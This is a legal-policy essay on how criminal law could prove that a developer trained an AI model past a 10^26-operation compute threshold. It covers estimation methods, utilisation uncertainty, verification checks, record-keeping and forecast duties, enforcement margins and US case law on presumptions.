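Companies are easier to convict than their executives. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report cash withdrawals by a customer who used several cheques at once. A federal appeals court let the jury combine what different employees knew. In an AI company, one team may know how many chips ran and another how fast they worked, and together they know the total compute. Other courts have been wary of combining employees' knowledge, so a statute should say whether prosecutors may do this.

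### Runs that stop short

The Sanders and Casar bill would punish attempts, which raises the opposite problem, because the run may never have reached the threshold. The Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Castro Alavez* (2026) shows what a prosecutor would then have to prove. A man tried to collect a package from his landlady, who was suspicious and didn't hand it over. She later opened it, found almost five kilograms of a methamphetamine mixture, and took it to the police. He admitted knowing that it probably contained drugs, but said he didn't know which drug or how much. Because he never received the package, prosecutors charged him with attempted possession as well as conspiracy.

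The court held that the higher penalty for an attempt requires proof that he intended to possess at least 500 grams, even though the completed crime requires no knowledge of the weight. Attempt requires specific intent because, without a completed act, the intent is what makes the conduct wrong. The court therefore threw out his sentence for the attempt. It refused to apply *Collazo* because that case concerned conspiracy, where the prosecutor need only prove the mental element of the underlying crime.

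The developer in the first section that planned a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 could therefore face an attempt charge if its plans showed the target, but an engineer who started the job knowing only that it was large could not. Under a ban with no mental element for the amount, the same engineer would be guilty if the run finished and innocent if a power cut stopped it. Requiring knowledge of the amount reduces that difference, since the engineer would be innocent in both cases.

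### Estimating from chips and time

Nobody reads a training total off a meter. Erben and colleagues describe two ways of estimating it. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve during training. It is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data and for earlier calculations to finish. For language models it usually falls between 20% and 60%.

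Suppose prosecutors find that a company rented 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days. Each has a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) on 16-bit numbers. At full speed they would have performed

30,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2.56 × 10^26 operations.

| Utilisation | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.1 × 10^25 | No |
| 35% | 9.0 × 10^25 | No |
| 40% | 1.03 × 10^26 | Yes |
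| 50% | 1.28 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 60% | 1.54 × 10^26 | Yes |

The run crossed the threshold if utilisation reached 39%. Meta's utilisation was between 38% and 43% when it trained Llama 3, so a jury could not be sure the run crossed the threshold even if it believed the company had performed exactly like Meta. That doubt would remain even if the other three inputs were accurate, so the company should be acquitted if the invoices are the only evidence.

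Those inputs may also be open to dispute. An H100 has about twice the peak speed on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the prosecutor must know which format the company used and when. The chips may have spent some of the 100 days on experiments or on answering customers' requests. When two jobs in different formats share a chip, current tools can't measure each job's use separately. In that case, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smaller format throughout, though they accept that this may overstate the total. This is sensible for a regulator deciding whom to inspect, but a criminal court can't fill a gap in the evidence with an assumption against the accused.

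### Estimating from the model and its data

The other method needs no information about chips. It is the approximation applied earlier to Falcon and Llama, in which a model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more go into working out how to adjust the parameters:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

If only part of a model is active for each token, only the active parameters count. A model with one trillion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would have taken about 1.02 × 10^26 operations.

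This formula is also an approximation, because it leaves out some work that grows with the length of the texts. For Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10^25, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. That gap doesn't matter when both figures are far below a 10^26 threshold. But a model at 9.6 × 10^25 on the simple formula could be above 10^26 on the detailed one, so a criminal statute or its regulations must say which to use.

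The two methods give similar totals with full information, but their results can differ by up to a factor of two when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. Erben and colleagues suggest reporting both estimates and taking their harmonic mean, an average that leans toward the lower figure. If one estimate is 9.0 × 10^25 and the other 1.28 × 10^26, the harmonic mean is about 1.06 × 10^26. A regulator could reasonably start its inquiries on that basis, but a prosecutor should need both estimates to be above the threshold, since an estimate below it is a good reason for doubt.

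For regulation, the study prefers the hardware method, partly because developers regard their architecture and data as secrets. I expect the opposite preference in a criminal case, because a court can order a company to produce its records under seal, and because parameters and tokens are exact counts, whereas utilisation is an average over thousands of chips.

### What the checks would give a court

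Erben and colleagues also review ways for a regulator to check the totals developers report and to find unreported runs. They wrote with administrative supervision in mind, and most of these methods would help an investigator more than a jury.

| Check | Runs it covers | What a court would get |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the two estimates, and perhaps a third from energy use | Reported | Signs of a false report, unless the developer made every figure match |
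| Cloud providers' records | Reported | An independent record of chips and hours, and an upper limit on the total |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Hidden | The names of those who had enough chips |
| A register of large clusters | Hidden | A list of possible suspects |
| Comparing a model's test scores with its stated compute | Both | A reason to investigate |
| Protected whistleblowers | Both | Documents, and testimony about what people knew |
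| Logging built into chips | Both | Something close to a direct count, but the technology isn't available yet |

Comparing estimates is the easiest check, since the EU AI Act already lets the Commission ask for the necessary documents. The study would treat only a gap of more than tenfold as implausible, which is far too loose a test for a threshold offence. Estimates of 9 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 would differ by just over twofold, yet only the higher one would indicate a crime.

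Cloud records are better evidence because they come from someone other than the accused, although some developers own the cloud company or belong to the same group. The records mostly show the maximum compute a developer could have used. A maximum below 10^26 operations rules out a crossing with that provider, but a higher one shows only that the developer could have crossed the threshold. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so European investigators would often need another country's help.

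A register of clusters would have missed the cluster in this example if it had used the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second. The 30,000 chips have a combined peak of about 3 × 10^19, less than a third of that, but can reach 10^26 operations in 100 days.

Whistleblowers are the only source in the table that can prove both the crossing and the mental element. An engineer who kept the weekly reports can show how fast the chips ran and testify that the executive read the reports.

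### Making developers keep records

Much of the doubt in the example exists because the prosecutor has no logs. The company almost certainly had them, since chips are expensive and developers closely track how well they use them. A legislature can require developers to keep these logs and make it an offence not to.

The records should include the chips used in each phase, their measured utilisation, the number format, the dates, the active parameters and the number of tokens. Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report, like a financial account, in which the developer justifies each estimate and exclusion. They also propose that regulators or standards bodies publish acceptable methods and margins of error. This would help defendants too, because it would be hard to show that a developer that followed the published method knew its total was wrong.

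The duty to keep records should begin well below the threshold, for example at 10^25 operations. The company in the example could not then escape the duty by disputing utilisation, because based on the invoices, the run used 5.1 × 10^25 operations even at 20% utilisation, five times the amount that requires records. It could still argue that the chips were doing something other than training, and the prosecutor would need some evidence on that point.

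Federal tax law similarly punishes wilful failure to keep required records with up to a year in prison. An AI offence should cover deliberate destruction or falsification of records and leave careless gaps to civil penalties. If destroying the logs carried one year and failing to register carried five, a developer who had failed to register would have a reason to destroy the logs. British drink-driving law avoids this problem by giving drivers who refuse a breath test the same maximum sentence as those who fail one. Developers should also have to keep the records for at least five years, the usual time limit for bringing a federal prosecution.

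The constitutional privilege against self-incrimination is a smaller obstacle to record-keeping duties than it seems. Companies don't have the privilege, and in *Shapiro v. United States* (1948) the Supreme Court held that it doesn't protect business records that a regulatory law requires. The Court later refused to apply that rule to laws aimed mainly at people already suspected of crimes. A duty to record the computation of every run above 10^25 operations is safe on this point, but a duty to record only violations of a ban would be much more doubtful for an individual developer.

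### Requiring a forecast

Knowledge is easier to prove if someone wrote down the expected total compute. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer has a reliable estimate once it commits its chips to the final run, usually between a few days and two weeks before training starts. By then it has run smaller trials and knows the likely utilisation, the size of the model and the amount of data. They recommend that developers notify the Commission at this point.

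A criminal statute could require the developer to file a forecast at that stage, signed by a senior executive, with high and low estimates of the total. The executive in the example would then have seen the count. The developer would also have to file a new forecast within, say, seven days of any decision that raised the expected total by more than 5%. The research lead's extension would trigger that duty, and a failure to update the forecast would be easier to prove than her belief about the final total.

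The offence should be knowingly filing a false forecast or knowingly failing to file or update one. An honest forecast that turns out wrong should not be an offence, because punishing it would bring back the difficulty that SB 1047 had with certificates about the future. Forecasts work poorly for developers that keep training the same model indefinitely, because they never commit to a final run. The law could instead require these developers to file a forecast every three months.

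### Leaving a margin above the line

Breath tests have a similar problem with measurement error. The limit in England is 35 micrograms of alcohol in 100 millilitres of breath, but the police don't normally prosecute below 40. An AI statute could write a similar margin into the law by starting the duty to register at 10^26 operations and the prison term at 1.2 × 10^26. Between the two figures, a developer that failed to register would face only a civil penalty.

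The margin protects honest mistakes near the line, but it doesn't help the prosecutor, who must prove the higher figure beyond reasonable doubt. In the example, that means showing a utilisation of at least 47% instead of 39%. A margin of 20% is reasonable if investigators have the developer's records, given the 6% gap between the two formulas for Llama. If they have to guess the inputs, the twofold gap between methods would call for a criminal line at 2 × 10^26, a large concession by the legislature to compensate for poor evidence. The record-keeping duty should therefore come first.

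### Presuming the crossing

A legislature might want the statute to presume that any developer that rented enough chips to reach 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation did reach that total, unless the developer proves otherwise. American courts would very probably reject this presumption in a criminal case, because the amount of compute is an element of the offence. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the jury could have understood the law as presuming that the accused intended the ordinary consequences of his acts.

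A statute may let a jury draw a conclusion without requiring it to. In *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed jurors to infer that people in a car possessed the guns found in it, because the facts of that case made the conclusion more likely than not. Jurors could similarly infer that an executive who signed a forecast knew the compute total. They could not safely infer from the invoices alone that the threshold was crossed, because the invoices are consistent with totals above and below it. European human rights law is somewhat more flexible and accepts presumptions against the accused within reasonable limits.

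It would be simpler to change what the prosecutor has to prove. A legislature could require registration when the chips' peak speed multiplied by the training time exceeds 2.5 × 10^26 operations, equivalent to 10^26 at 40% utilisation. The company in the example would be just above that line at 2.56 × 10^26, whatever its utilisation, and its invoices and job records would be enough to prove it. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court gave legislatures considerable freedom to define crimes this way and leave the accused to prove a separate defence, but warned that there are limits. The statute would have to specify the number format used for the peak speed and count only the time that chips spent on training.

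This rule would sometimes cover a developer that used its chips inefficiently and trained a model with only 6 × 10^25 operations. That matters little if the developer only has to fill in a form, but a ban written in the same way could send people to prison for using chips inefficiently. For a registration offence, the rule would also remove the executive's best excuse, that she never saw a count of operations, because she did approve the budget for 30,000 chips and 100 days.
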